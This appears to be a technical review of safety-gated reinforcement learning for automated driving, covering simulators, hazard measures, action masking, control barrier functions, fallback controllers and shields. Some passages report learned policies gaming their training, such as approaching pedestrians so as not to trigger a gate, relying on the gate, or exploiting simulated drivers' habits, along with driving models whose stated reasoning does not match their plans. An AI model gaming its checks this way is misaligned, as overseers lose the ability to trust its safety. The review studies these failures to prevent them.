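# Safety-gated reinforcement learning for driving: retraining and evaluating policies in simulation

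## Background: learned driving policies, simulators and hazard gates

A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a planned path that a lower-level controller follows. Reinforcement learning is one way to train the network. The network drives, a program scores the driving with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that later driving scores higher.

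Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and in traffic the errors include collisions. Researchers therefore often pair the policy with a hazard gate, a module that detects danger and responds by changing the policy's action, switching to another controller, or, during training, changing the reward. Engineers can add a gate to a trained policy or retrain the policy with the gate in place, and the two approaches can produce quite different driving.

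### One driving episode

Reinforcement learning divides driving into episodes, and each episode into short time steps. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. The ego vehicle (the one the policy drives) starts at one of 101 points in a small simulated town and follows a route to another. At each step the policy receives an observation, here a top-down image of the surroundings, 224 pixels square and coloured by object type, along with the car's speed, its current controls and the next 15 points of the route, spaced two metres apart. The policy then outputs an action, which is two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, and the other sets the throttle if positive or the brake if negative.

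The simulator then moves every object forward by one step. This produces the next state, a new observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats until the car has covered 3,000 metres. The episode ends early if the car hits something, stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds, or strays more than three metres from the centre of its lane.

The state is everything in the simulated world, and the observation is the part of it that the policy receives. If a policy drives from a camera, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is in the state but not in the observation. Huang and colleagues draw their top-down picture from the simulator's labels, which no real car has.

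The reward expresses what the designer wants. In the paper that introduced the simulator CARLA, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used a weighted sum of five terms: speed and progress towards the goal counted in the policy's favour, and collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the oncoming lane counted against it. The policy's objective is the discounted return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode and gives later ones less weight:

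G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision three seconds away counts at about 74% of its full penalty, and one ten seconds away at about 37%. A policy can learn to brake early even if braking itself isn't rewarded, because a drive in which the car slowed in time has a higher return than one that ended in a crash. If a crash ends the episode, the return also loses any rewards from the rest of the drive.

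After a batch of driving, a learning algorithm updates the policy. Three algorithms recur in this field.

- **Q-learning** estimates the return that each available action would bring in the current situation and picks the action with the highest estimate, so driving researchers who use it cut steering and throttle into a short list of settings.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far a single update can move the policy.
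- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) trains the policy against a learned estimate of the return and adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

All three are model-free, meaning they learn from experience without building a model of how traffic moves. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 studies that used CARLA, more than 80% of which used model-free methods.

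### Why training happens in simulators

This trial and error is too dangerous for public roads and requires too much driving. A policy that learns safety from a collision penalty has to collide to learn. Some scenes are too dangerous to stage at all, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running into the road. Their own experiment ran for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, and they considered that little. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO and similar algorithms work well with billions of samples. At ten steps a second, a real car would have to drive non-stop for more than three years to complete one billion steps.

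Simulator speed therefore matters a great deal. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, an older simulator, Nocturne, trained at 2,000 steps per second and needed about 48 hours before its cars reached their goals 80% of the time. PufferDrive trained at 320,000 steps per second and reached the same success rate in about four minutes. Faster simulators are usually less realistic, especially in what the policy sees.

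CARLA is one of the more realistic simulators. It runs on a video-game engine and renders towns built by digital artists, with weather, pedestrians and simulated cameras. Its traffic follows simple rules for keeping lanes, obeying lights and avoiding collisions. But it has few towns, and a policy trained in one often fails in another. To address this, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built MetaDrive, which generates roads automatically. It picks a road block at random, rotates it to fit an open end of the existing map, and keeps it if it doesn't overlap anything. MetaDrive gives up photorealistic rendering to run at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. It can also import real maps.

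Another group of simulators starts from recorded traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator of the same name, which replays or alters more than 100,000 nine-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. GPUDrive uses the same Waymo scenes and, according to Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) in *GPUDrive*, simulates over a million steps per second. Waymax and GPUDrive are fast partly because they represent the street as boxes and lines, without camera images.

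Reinforcement learning needs a closed loop, in which the policy's actions change what happens next. Under log replay, however, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If a hazard gate brakes where the human driver in the recording kept going, the car behind can follow its recorded path into the ego vehicle, and the simulator logs a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. nuPlan and Waymax can instead let other vehicles adjust their speed to the gap ahead. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model, so a pedestrian who steps out won't hesitate or jump back in response to the ego vehicle.

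Recent work also explores simulators that are less detailed than rendered towns but more visual than bare geometry. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a driver's-eye view of a world made of plain boxes and strips, at 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. Rowe and colleagues then adapt the network to real camera data by changing only the part that processes images.

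### Three places where a gate can act

Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h along a street lined with parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a little over two seconds away. The policy continues to output light throttle.

A gate can stand between the action the policy proposes and the action the vehicle executes. In the scene, it receives "light throttle" and passes on "brake". *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety filter, a gate that changes actions that could make a failure unavoidable. Here the test is whether the car could still stop after the proposed action. A filter that interferes as little as possible might therefore allow the throttle at 25 metres, while there is still room to stop, and intervene only as the gap shrinks towards the braking distance.

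*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the possible changes into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement would substitute some safe action, such as a full stop. Projection would find the safe action closest to the proposed one, perhaps gentle braking. Masking would remove throttle from the options before the policy chooses.

A hazard gate can temporarily hand control from the learned policy to another controller. This pattern comes from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first devised for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects between them. In a car, the learned policy is the high-performance controller. When the monitor detects a pedestrian, for example,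 a fallback controller brakes the car to a stop in its lane, and the policy's outputs have no effect in the meantime. The monitor can also switch back once the situation is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

One system can combine both kinds of gate. The robot controllers in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first search for a safe action near the proposed one, and use a learned fallback if they find none. Gates can also check for problems other than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same architecture to check whether a vehicle can still complete its assigned trip after a given command.

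When the gate acts on the training reward, it changes only the score. The car still executes the light throttle, and in the simulator it may well hit the pedestrian. In Huang and colleagues' system, an object detector checks the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and several kinds of animal. When it finds one, a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text, writes a short description of the danger, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The program compares the image with that description and lowers the speed at which the car earns full reward. Light throttle then scores worse than braking, and over many such scenes the policy shifts towards braking.

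Gates on the action and on the controller normally remain in the vehicle after training. They have to work from real sensors and within one control cycle, but they can prevent a collision even if the policy has learned nothing about the danger. A gate on the reward may exist only in training, in which case all the protection on the road has to come from what the policy learned. Huang and colleagues discard the detector and the VLM before deployment, partly because a VLM takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds per answer and a car needs new commands every 20 to 100 milliseconds.

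This division has exceptions. In *CBF-RL* (2025), robots train with both an action filter and a reward term that discourages filter interventions, then run without the filter. The tests are walking around obstacles and climbing stairs, which are quite different from driving in city traffic.

### Adding a gate and retraining with it

The simplest way to gate a policy's actions is to add the gate after training and leave the policy unchanged. Because throttle always produced acceleration during training, the policy keeps proposing the same actions even when the gate overrides them. In the pedestrian scene, the gate brakes and the car slows below the policy's usual speed, so the policy proposes more throttle, which the gate overrides again. The car drives badly, even if it stays safe. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of control systems in which this loop led to "chattering", a jerky oscillation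 between the policy's commands and the filter's corrections.

Retraining makes the gate part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the gate outputs φ(s, a), which is a itself if a is safe and a safe substitute otherwise. During retraining, the simulator moves the car according to φ(s, a), and Oh and colleagues also compute the reward from φ(s, a). If the policy keeps proposing throttle near pedestrians, the car therefore brakes suddenly and loses progress. The policy can raise its return by approaching pedestrians in a way that doesn't trigger the gate.

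This adaptation needs no separate penalty for danger. The task reward in *FAITH* (2026) contains no safety term, and the filter affects the policy only through what happens after an intervention. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives an example of such training with a drifting vehicle. In early episodes, the filter heavily altered the policy's steering plan, and the car's errors still grew large enough to end the episode. Later, the policy's own plans became smoother and the filter made fewer corrections.

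A policy can need fewer corrections from the gate and still be unsafe without it. When a policy trains behind a reliable gate, it rarely encounters the consequences of its worst proposals. If interventions reduce its reward only slightly, training does little to discourage those proposals, and the policy may come to depend on the gate more than the original policy did. Anyone who reports that a gated system is safe should therefore say which policy was driving, whether it had trained with the gate, and whether the gate was active during the test.

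Research on these systems addresses three questions. The first is whether the gate detects the danger. The detector of Huang and colleagues works from a fixed list of object types, and they acknowledge that it can miss hazards that are outside the list or hidden by bad weather or other objects. The second is what the policy learns from the gate. The policy may learn to anticipate pedestrians, but it may also learn to rely on the gate's corrections, or to avoid risk by barely moving. The third is whether the result holds on other roads, in other traffic, in another simulator or in a real car. Fu and colleagues found that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated drivers around it, succeeding by exploiting habits that real drivers may not share.

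## What counts as a hazard and how it is detected

A hazard gate compares a measure of danger with a threshold and fires when the measure crosses it. The choice of measure determines which sensors and maps the gate needs, how early it can fire and which dangers it will miss. Some gates use simple physical measures, such as the distance to the car in front. Others use a list of dangerous objects, a risk score learned from data, or a calculation of whether the car can still avoid a crash.

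### Collisions and time to collision

The simplest definition of a hazard is a recorded collision. A simulator can register every contact between the ego vehicle and another object, so this definition needs no sensors and leaves little room for dispute. It works well for penalising a policy during training or counting failures in a test. But a collision is detected too late for braking to prevent it, and this definition does not count near misses, so passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare is treated the same as leaving a whole lane.

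Time to collision (TTC) gives advance warning. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012*, which covers emergency braking systems, defines it as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary truck 30 metres ahead has a TTC of two seconds. To calculate it, the gate needs only the distance and closing speed, both of which radar can measure.

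Time to collision (TTC) assumes that all road users keep their current speed. If the ego vehicle follows another car at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, even if the gap is only five metres. The TTC does not reflect the danger until the front car starts to brake. Engineers therefore tend to combine TTC with other limits. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* treats a state as safe only if the distance to a collision, the TTC and the margin to the edge of the road are all above set minimums.

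### Stopping distance

A fixed TTC threshold has another weakness, which a short calculation brings out. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second it covers 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/(2 × 6) metres while braking, so

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/12.

A gate that fires at a time to collision (TTC) of two seconds with a stationary obstacle fires at a distance of 2v, where v is the vehicle's speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it exceeds 2v at high enough speeds.

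| Speed | Gate fires at | Distance needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 m | 13.3 m | 6.7 m to spare |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 30 m | 26.25 m | 3.75 m to spare |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 36 m | 36 m | none |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 50 m | 64.6 m | 14.6 m short |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 m | 90 m | 30 m short |

Above 18 m/s, the gate fires too late to prevent a collision, but it still makes the collision less severe. At 25 m/s, the car travels 12.5 metres before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 37.5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, roughly half its original speed.

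The remedy is a warning time that rises with speed. Dividing the stopping distance by v gives 0.5 + v/12 seconds, which is 1.75 seconds at 15 m/s and about 2.6 seconds at 25 m/s. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane-keeping systems, has a formula of the same form. When another vehicle cuts in at a steady, slower speed, the system must avoid a collision if the TTC at that moment exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is now the difference in speed. This amounts to braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay.

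The regulation also defines "imminent collision risk" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision. Again assuming a half-second delay, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs to brake at exactly 5 m/s² when the two-second gate triggers. At 25 m/s it needs 8.3 m/s², more than the brakes in this example can deliver.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most obstacles in traffic are moving, and the car in front may brake at any time. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules for handling this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, a car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing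 another.

RSS turns the rule about hitting from behind into a minimum gap. It assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as a_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc during its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than a_min. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

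or zero if the result is negative. When the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate while reacting, the formula reduces to the stopping distance above.

When two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s, the safe gap under RSS is 25.5 metres, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds, no acceleration, and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. A gap of 15 metres is therefore dangerous under RSS, although the TTC is infinite.

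A gap that is too short counts as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also unsafe, so a car alongside in the next lane triggers nothing until the two move closer together. Once the situation is dangerous, the rear car must brake at a_min or harder after its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions occur on roads with a shared lane geometry if every car follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports part of this result with a machine-checked proof, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the rules for driving in line prevent collisions within the model.

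These proofs depend on the assumed values. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap in the example rises from 25.5 to 33.3 metres. If designers assume nothing about its brakes and let a_max go to infinity, the gap becomes 64.6 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values, because the values set out what drivers may assume about each other.

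RSS needs the position and speed of every nearby road user, along with lane geometry and rights of way. It is meant to keep the car from ever causing an accident, but other vehicles can still hit it. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, and the only way never to be in that position is not to drive.

### The failure set and the largest safe set

Another approach works backwards from the crash to find the states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the vehicle does. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama, quoted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), called these inevitable collision states.

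The formal version begins with the failure set, the states that the designer considers unacceptable. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns racing, the failure set contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. A function g(s) measures the safety margin in state s, and the failure set is

F = {s : g(s) < 0}.

For a car approaching an obstacle, g can be the gap between them. A positive gap means only that the car hasn't crashed yet, and from some states outside F it will crash whatever it does next. The useful set is therefore the largest safe set, Ω*, which contains every state from which the car can stay out of F forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls it the viability kernel.

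A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, the car has an action that is certain to keep it in the set. Oh and colleagues define Ω* as the largest controlled invariant set that doesn't overlap F. An action is then safe if it is certain to leave the car inside Ω*. Their theorem about training behind a filter is based on this definition of safety.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates the idea with a robot approaching a wall. The same picture works for a car that can brake at 6 m/s², responds instantly and can't steer around the obstacle. If the gap is d and the speed is v,

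- the failure set is d < 0;
- the largest safe set is d ≥ v²/12.

At 25 m/s, the edge of the safe set is 52.1 metres from the obstacle. The two-second gate fires at 50 metres, when the car has left the safe set and even instant braking would not prevent a collision. With a half-second delay, the gate would have to fire 12.5 metres before the car reaches that edge. If the car could also swerve into an empty lane, the safe set would be larger, and a gate based only on braking would sometimes fire unnecessarily.

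This definition is the most precise of those in use, but the hardest to compute. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the gap and speed in the example give 10,000 cells. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, give 10¹⁶. Engineers often use a barrier function instead, a formula that certifies a smaller region inside the safe set. A gate that uses one may intervene in states that were still safe.

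The safe set also depends on what other road users might do. If the designer assumes that any neighbouring vehicle may swerve at any moment, almost no state on a busy motorway is safe. In recorded traffic, the other vehicles' movements are known. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes how to search such recordings for any evasive path that the tyres' grip would have allowed. The collision becomes unavoidable once no such path remains. Researchers can use that moment to judge whether a warning measure would have triggered in time, but a safety gate used on the road has to predict what the other vehicles will do.

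### Object lists and learned risk scores

All of these calculations need distances and speeds, and many also need predicted paths. A gate that works from camera images can start with something simpler, such as the list of dangerous object classes in Huang and colleagues' DriveVLM-RL. A class label doesn't show where an object is or where it is heading, so a pedestrian behind a railing counts the same as one in the road. The list may also leave out hazards such as a stalled car or a fallen load.

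A network can also learn a risk score from driving data. Training labels are hard to obtain because nobody can measure the true risk at a point on the road the way they can measure its distance. Designers usually calculate risk values from hand-chosen formulas and train the network to reproduce them. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead trained a system called DRiF to learn which of two places is riskier.

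DRiF produces a risk map of the area around the car, seen from above. For each moment of recorded driving in CARLA, a program samples 300 points. Half come from places that matter to the car's plans, such as its own future path and those of other road users, and half come at random from lanes the car could reach. The program then pairs up points and labels the riskier one in each pair, using a fixed order of priority:

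1. places where the ego vehicle and another road user would be at the same time;
2. places where their paths conflict at different times;
3. places that another road user is going to occupy.

If both points belong to the same class, a more detailed score decides between them, and the program treats near ties as equal. When point i is riskier than point j, training minimises

max(0, γ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)),

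where rᵢ and rⱼ are the predicted risks and γ is the margin by which they should differ. With γ set to 1, predictions of 3 and 1 give a loss of zero, and predictions of 1 and 3 give a loss of 3. The network has to get the order right by a clear margin, but it doesn't have to match any particular value. Hand-set numbers still enter the method, since thresholds determine which class a point belongs to.

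Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in CARLA. They compared it with TransFuser++, the strongest existing system in their tests, and gave both systems four frames of input. The benchmark's driving score combines route progress with penalties for infractions.

| System | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
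| TransFuser++ | 85.65 | 69.09% | 22.73% |
| DRiF | 88.78 | 75.91% | 15.91% |

DRiF collided on 35 routes and TransFuser++ on 50. When Tian and colleagues trained DRiF to predict absolute risk values, its driving score fell to 85.41, about the same as TransFuser++'s. This suggests that most of the gain came from learning the order of risks rather than from the risk labels themselves. With only a single frame as input, however, DRiF collided more often than TransFuser++ (on 25.45% of routes compared with 20.45%), perhaps because one frame shows little about how other road users are moving.

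DRiF learned from an expert driver's recordings, without reinforcement learning. Its risk map shapes the features that the planner uses, but nothing overrides the plan, so DRiF isn't a gate. Turning the map into a gate would require a threshold for when to brake. Training doesn't determine that threshold, because adding 10 to every risk value leaves the loss unchanged. Engineers would have to set it by testing against known hazards.

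The rules behind DRiF's labels also limit what it can learn, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cover only a few kinds of risk. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) relies less on rules and takes its comparisons from the structure of safety-critical events in recordings of everyday driving.

### Misses, false alarms and hidden hazards

A gate can miss a hazard, by not firing or by firing too late to help, or it can raise a false alarm by firing when there is no hazard. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives an example of how hard it can be to avoid both errors. A driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. To an automated car at the back of the queue, the approach looks identical to the start of a rear-end crash. A gate that fired on every such approach would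 make the car take evasive action many times a day, but a gate that ignored them all would miss the real crash.

Raising the TTC threshold makes the gate less likely to fire too late, but it also causes more unnecessary interventions. In the stopping-distance example, a threshold of three seconds gives a car at 25 m/s 75 metres in which to stop, 10 more than it needs. But at 10 m/s the gate fires 30 metres from a queue at a traffic light, although the car needs only 13 metres to stop and the policy may have been about to brake gently anyway. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 seconds removes many of these interventions, but the gate then fires too late at any speed above 12 m/s.

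A better measure of danger can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. The speed-dependent warning time does this by triggering warnings earlier on fast roads and later on slow ones. Learned scores still leave considerable overlap between safe and dangerous scenes. The risk score in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.792 on the FLUID dataset. A randomly chosen hazardous scene therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wherever the threshold is set, some hazards fall below it or some safe scenes fall above it.

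Even a low error rate can be a problem because a gate makes many decisions. A gate that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly fires on one safe check in 10,000, the car brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour. In practice, the errors would probably cluster because consecutive checks are similar.

Some hazards become visible only when it is too late to brake. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the car needs nearly 16 metres to stop, so a gate that waits for the pedestrian to appear cannot prevent the collision by braking. To stop in time, the car must already be travelling at less than about 34 km/h. RSS therefore has a rule about limited visibility, and a gate needs some way to treat hidden space as dangerous. The United Nations regulation imposes narrower duties. The system must avoid a crossing pedestrian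 at up to 60 km/h only if the view is unobstructed, and must avoid a vehicle that cuts in only if that vehicle has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds.

Perception errors use up the margin in the same way. At 15 m/s, the two-second gate leaves a margin of 3.75 metres. If the detector needs an extra 0.3 seconds to confirm that an object is real, the car travels another 4.5 metres, which is more than the margin. Overestimating the distance by four metres has the same effect.

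A driving system may detect an object without treating it as a hazard. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edited real camera recordings to place a pedestrian or a stationary car directly in the ego vehicle's path. It then compared the paths planned with and without the object by six driving models, which were built on large networks first trained on language and images or on video. A standard object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, but the driving models mostly planned to drive into them. The lowest rate of unsafe plans was 62%, for one model with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. Excluding scenes where braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

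Two of the models output written reasoning before a planned path. The reasoning usually identified the pedestrian as a hazard, but in most cases the planned path didn't change enough to avoid a collision. The reasoning described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases for one model and 24% for the other. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict that cars ahead are moving. A separate gate with an ordinary detector could plausibly catch some of these cases, though the inserted objects were clearly visible and real hazards often aren't.

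### Deriving hazards from the whole system

Each definition so far starts from something easy to measure, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses the designer wants to prevent. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to reinforcement learning. The analyst lists the losses, such as a death or a failed mission, and then the hazards that could lead to them. The next steps are to identify the control actions that could cause each hazard, find out why the policy might take them, and change the training or restrict the conditions in which the policy operates.

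In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system itself that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The hazard is therefore the ego vehicle approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop, not the pedestrian. This definition is much closer to the idea of a largest safe set than to a list of object classes.

Defining hazards by starting from losses also includes failures that involve no collision. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars received faulty route commands that made them skip checkpoints or enter restricted areas. Monitors that checked only for local dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 drives per monitor type.

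Conventional STPA assumes that the analyst can pick out individual control actions and study each in its context, which is difficult when the control logic is spread across a neural network. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead split the task into phases and test the policy in each one, while adding disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone that had trained with PPO for 20 million steps. For the phase in which the drone avoids obstacles, they identified four unsafe actions, which carry over readily to a braking gate:

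| Unsafe action by the drone | Equivalent in a braking gate |
|---|---|
| Doesn't avoid an obstacle | Miss |
| Takes avoiding action with no obstacle present | False alarm |
| Avoids the obstacle too late | Late firing |
| Avoids the obstacle too weakly | Too little braking |

A test that checks only whether the gate fired would overlook too little braking, because the detection was correct and on time.

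In the drone tests, the success rate for passing a single tree fell from 100% in still air to 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to evasive manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres, which the success rate does not measure.

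They responded by adding training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they report no results from the retrained policy. They also acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard and that the simulator may leave out some real-world hazards.

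## Gates that block or replace the policy's action

Once a gate detects a hazard, it needs a rule for determining what the car does. It can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, replace an unsafe choice afterwards, change it to the nearest safe action, or hand the car to another controller. This rule matters as much as the detection, because a gate that can only brake will stop the car in many places where a human driver would steer around the hazard.

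### Masking and replacement

Masking is easiest when the policy chooses from a short list. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, gave their policy four actions: speed up, keep speed, slow down and change lane. At each step the gate checks four gaps, to the vehicles ahead and behind in the current lane and in the adjacent one. The test for each gap resembles the minimum gap in RSS. The results select a row in a table of permitted actions, which condenses to this:

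| Gaps that are too short | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| None | All four |
| One or both in the adjacent lane | Speed up, keep speed, slow down |
| Behind in the current lane | Speed up, keep speed, change lane |
| Ahead in the current lane | Slow down, change lane |
| Ahead in the current lane, and one or both in the adjacent lane | Slow down |
| Ahead and behind in the current lane | Change lane |
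| All four | Keep speed |

The last row shows a weakness of masks. The policy must always have an action to choose, so the table lists keeping speed as safe even when every check has failed. Keeping speed may be the least bad option, but the distance checks don't show that it avoids a collision.

For a Q-learning policy, replacing an unsafe action can give the same result as masking. If the gate checks actions from highest to lowest estimated return and executes the first safe one, it executes the same action the policy would have picked with the unsafe actions masked.

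The two designs can make the car behave differently when the policy assigns probabilities to its actions. Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 60%, keep its speed with 30% and brake with 10%, and only accelerating is unsafe. A gate that always substitutes braking makes the car brake 70% of the time. A gate that removes acceleration and rescales the other probabilities makes it keep its speed 75% of the time and brake 25%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method, which preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions.

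### Projection to the nearest safe action

Steering and throttle usually take continuous values, so a gate can also look for the smallest correction. If a_p is the proposed action, the executed action a is the one that

minimises ‖a − a_p‖², subject to a being safe.

A control barrier function gives a condition for "safe" that a computer can check at every step. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the gate permits only actions for which

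dh/dt ≥ −αh(s),

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. It therefore never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), and the car never crosses the edge.

For the car from the previous section, which brakes at up to 6 m/s² and responds instantly, the margin is h = d − v²/12. If the car accelerates at a, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate va/6. The condition then becomes

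a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1).

At 15 m/s, with α set to 1 per second, the limit tightens as the obstacle gets closer:

| Gap | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 3.75 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the gate allows it at 40 metres and replaces it with gentle braking at 30 metres. Doubling α would allow the acceleration at 30 metres too, but the car would have to brake harder later.

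The guarantee depends on the brakes performing as the formula assumes. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but at that distance the gate would still command less than full braking.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture combines a policy, a monitor and a fallback controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), a recent extension, requires the fallback to be able to keep the car inside a controlled invariant set, and the monitor to switch to the fallback before the car leaves that set. A fallback that can only brake has a smaller set than one that can also steer, so it needs the monitor to switch earlier.

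Returning control to the policy needs a separate rule. If the policy takes over the moment the danger passes, it may drive straight back into it, and control can flip between policy and fallback many times. In *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the fallback drives for at least 20 steps, about one second, and then keeps control until the car is back within the monitor's limits. Designers can also make the limit for returning control stricter than the limit for taking it, for example by switching to the fallback at a TTC of two seconds and back to the policy only above three.

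Bansal and colleagues give the policy a second chance before the fallback acts:

```
a = action proposed by the policy
if a passes the safety check:
    execute a
else:
    tell the policy which limits a violates
    b = new action proposed by the policy
    if b passes the safety check:
        execute b
    else:
        execute the fallback action
```

The program can execute only an action that has passed the check or the fallback action. The executed action is therefore safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe fallback action is always available. This proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the policy can be any kind of network.

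### Computing a shield from a model and a risk limit

A shield uses a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. The designer marks some states as bad, such as those with a collision, and sets a limit on the probability of ever reaching one.

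The computation starts with V(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s if every later action is as safe as possible. V is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere

V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A program starts with V at zero outside the bad states and recalculates every state until the values settle.

If the limit is zero, the shield permits an action only when V is zero in every state that could follow. Such a shield is safe, and it never interferes with a policy that was already safe. But almost every action in traffic carries a small chance of a collision, so a shield with a zero limit would block almost every action.

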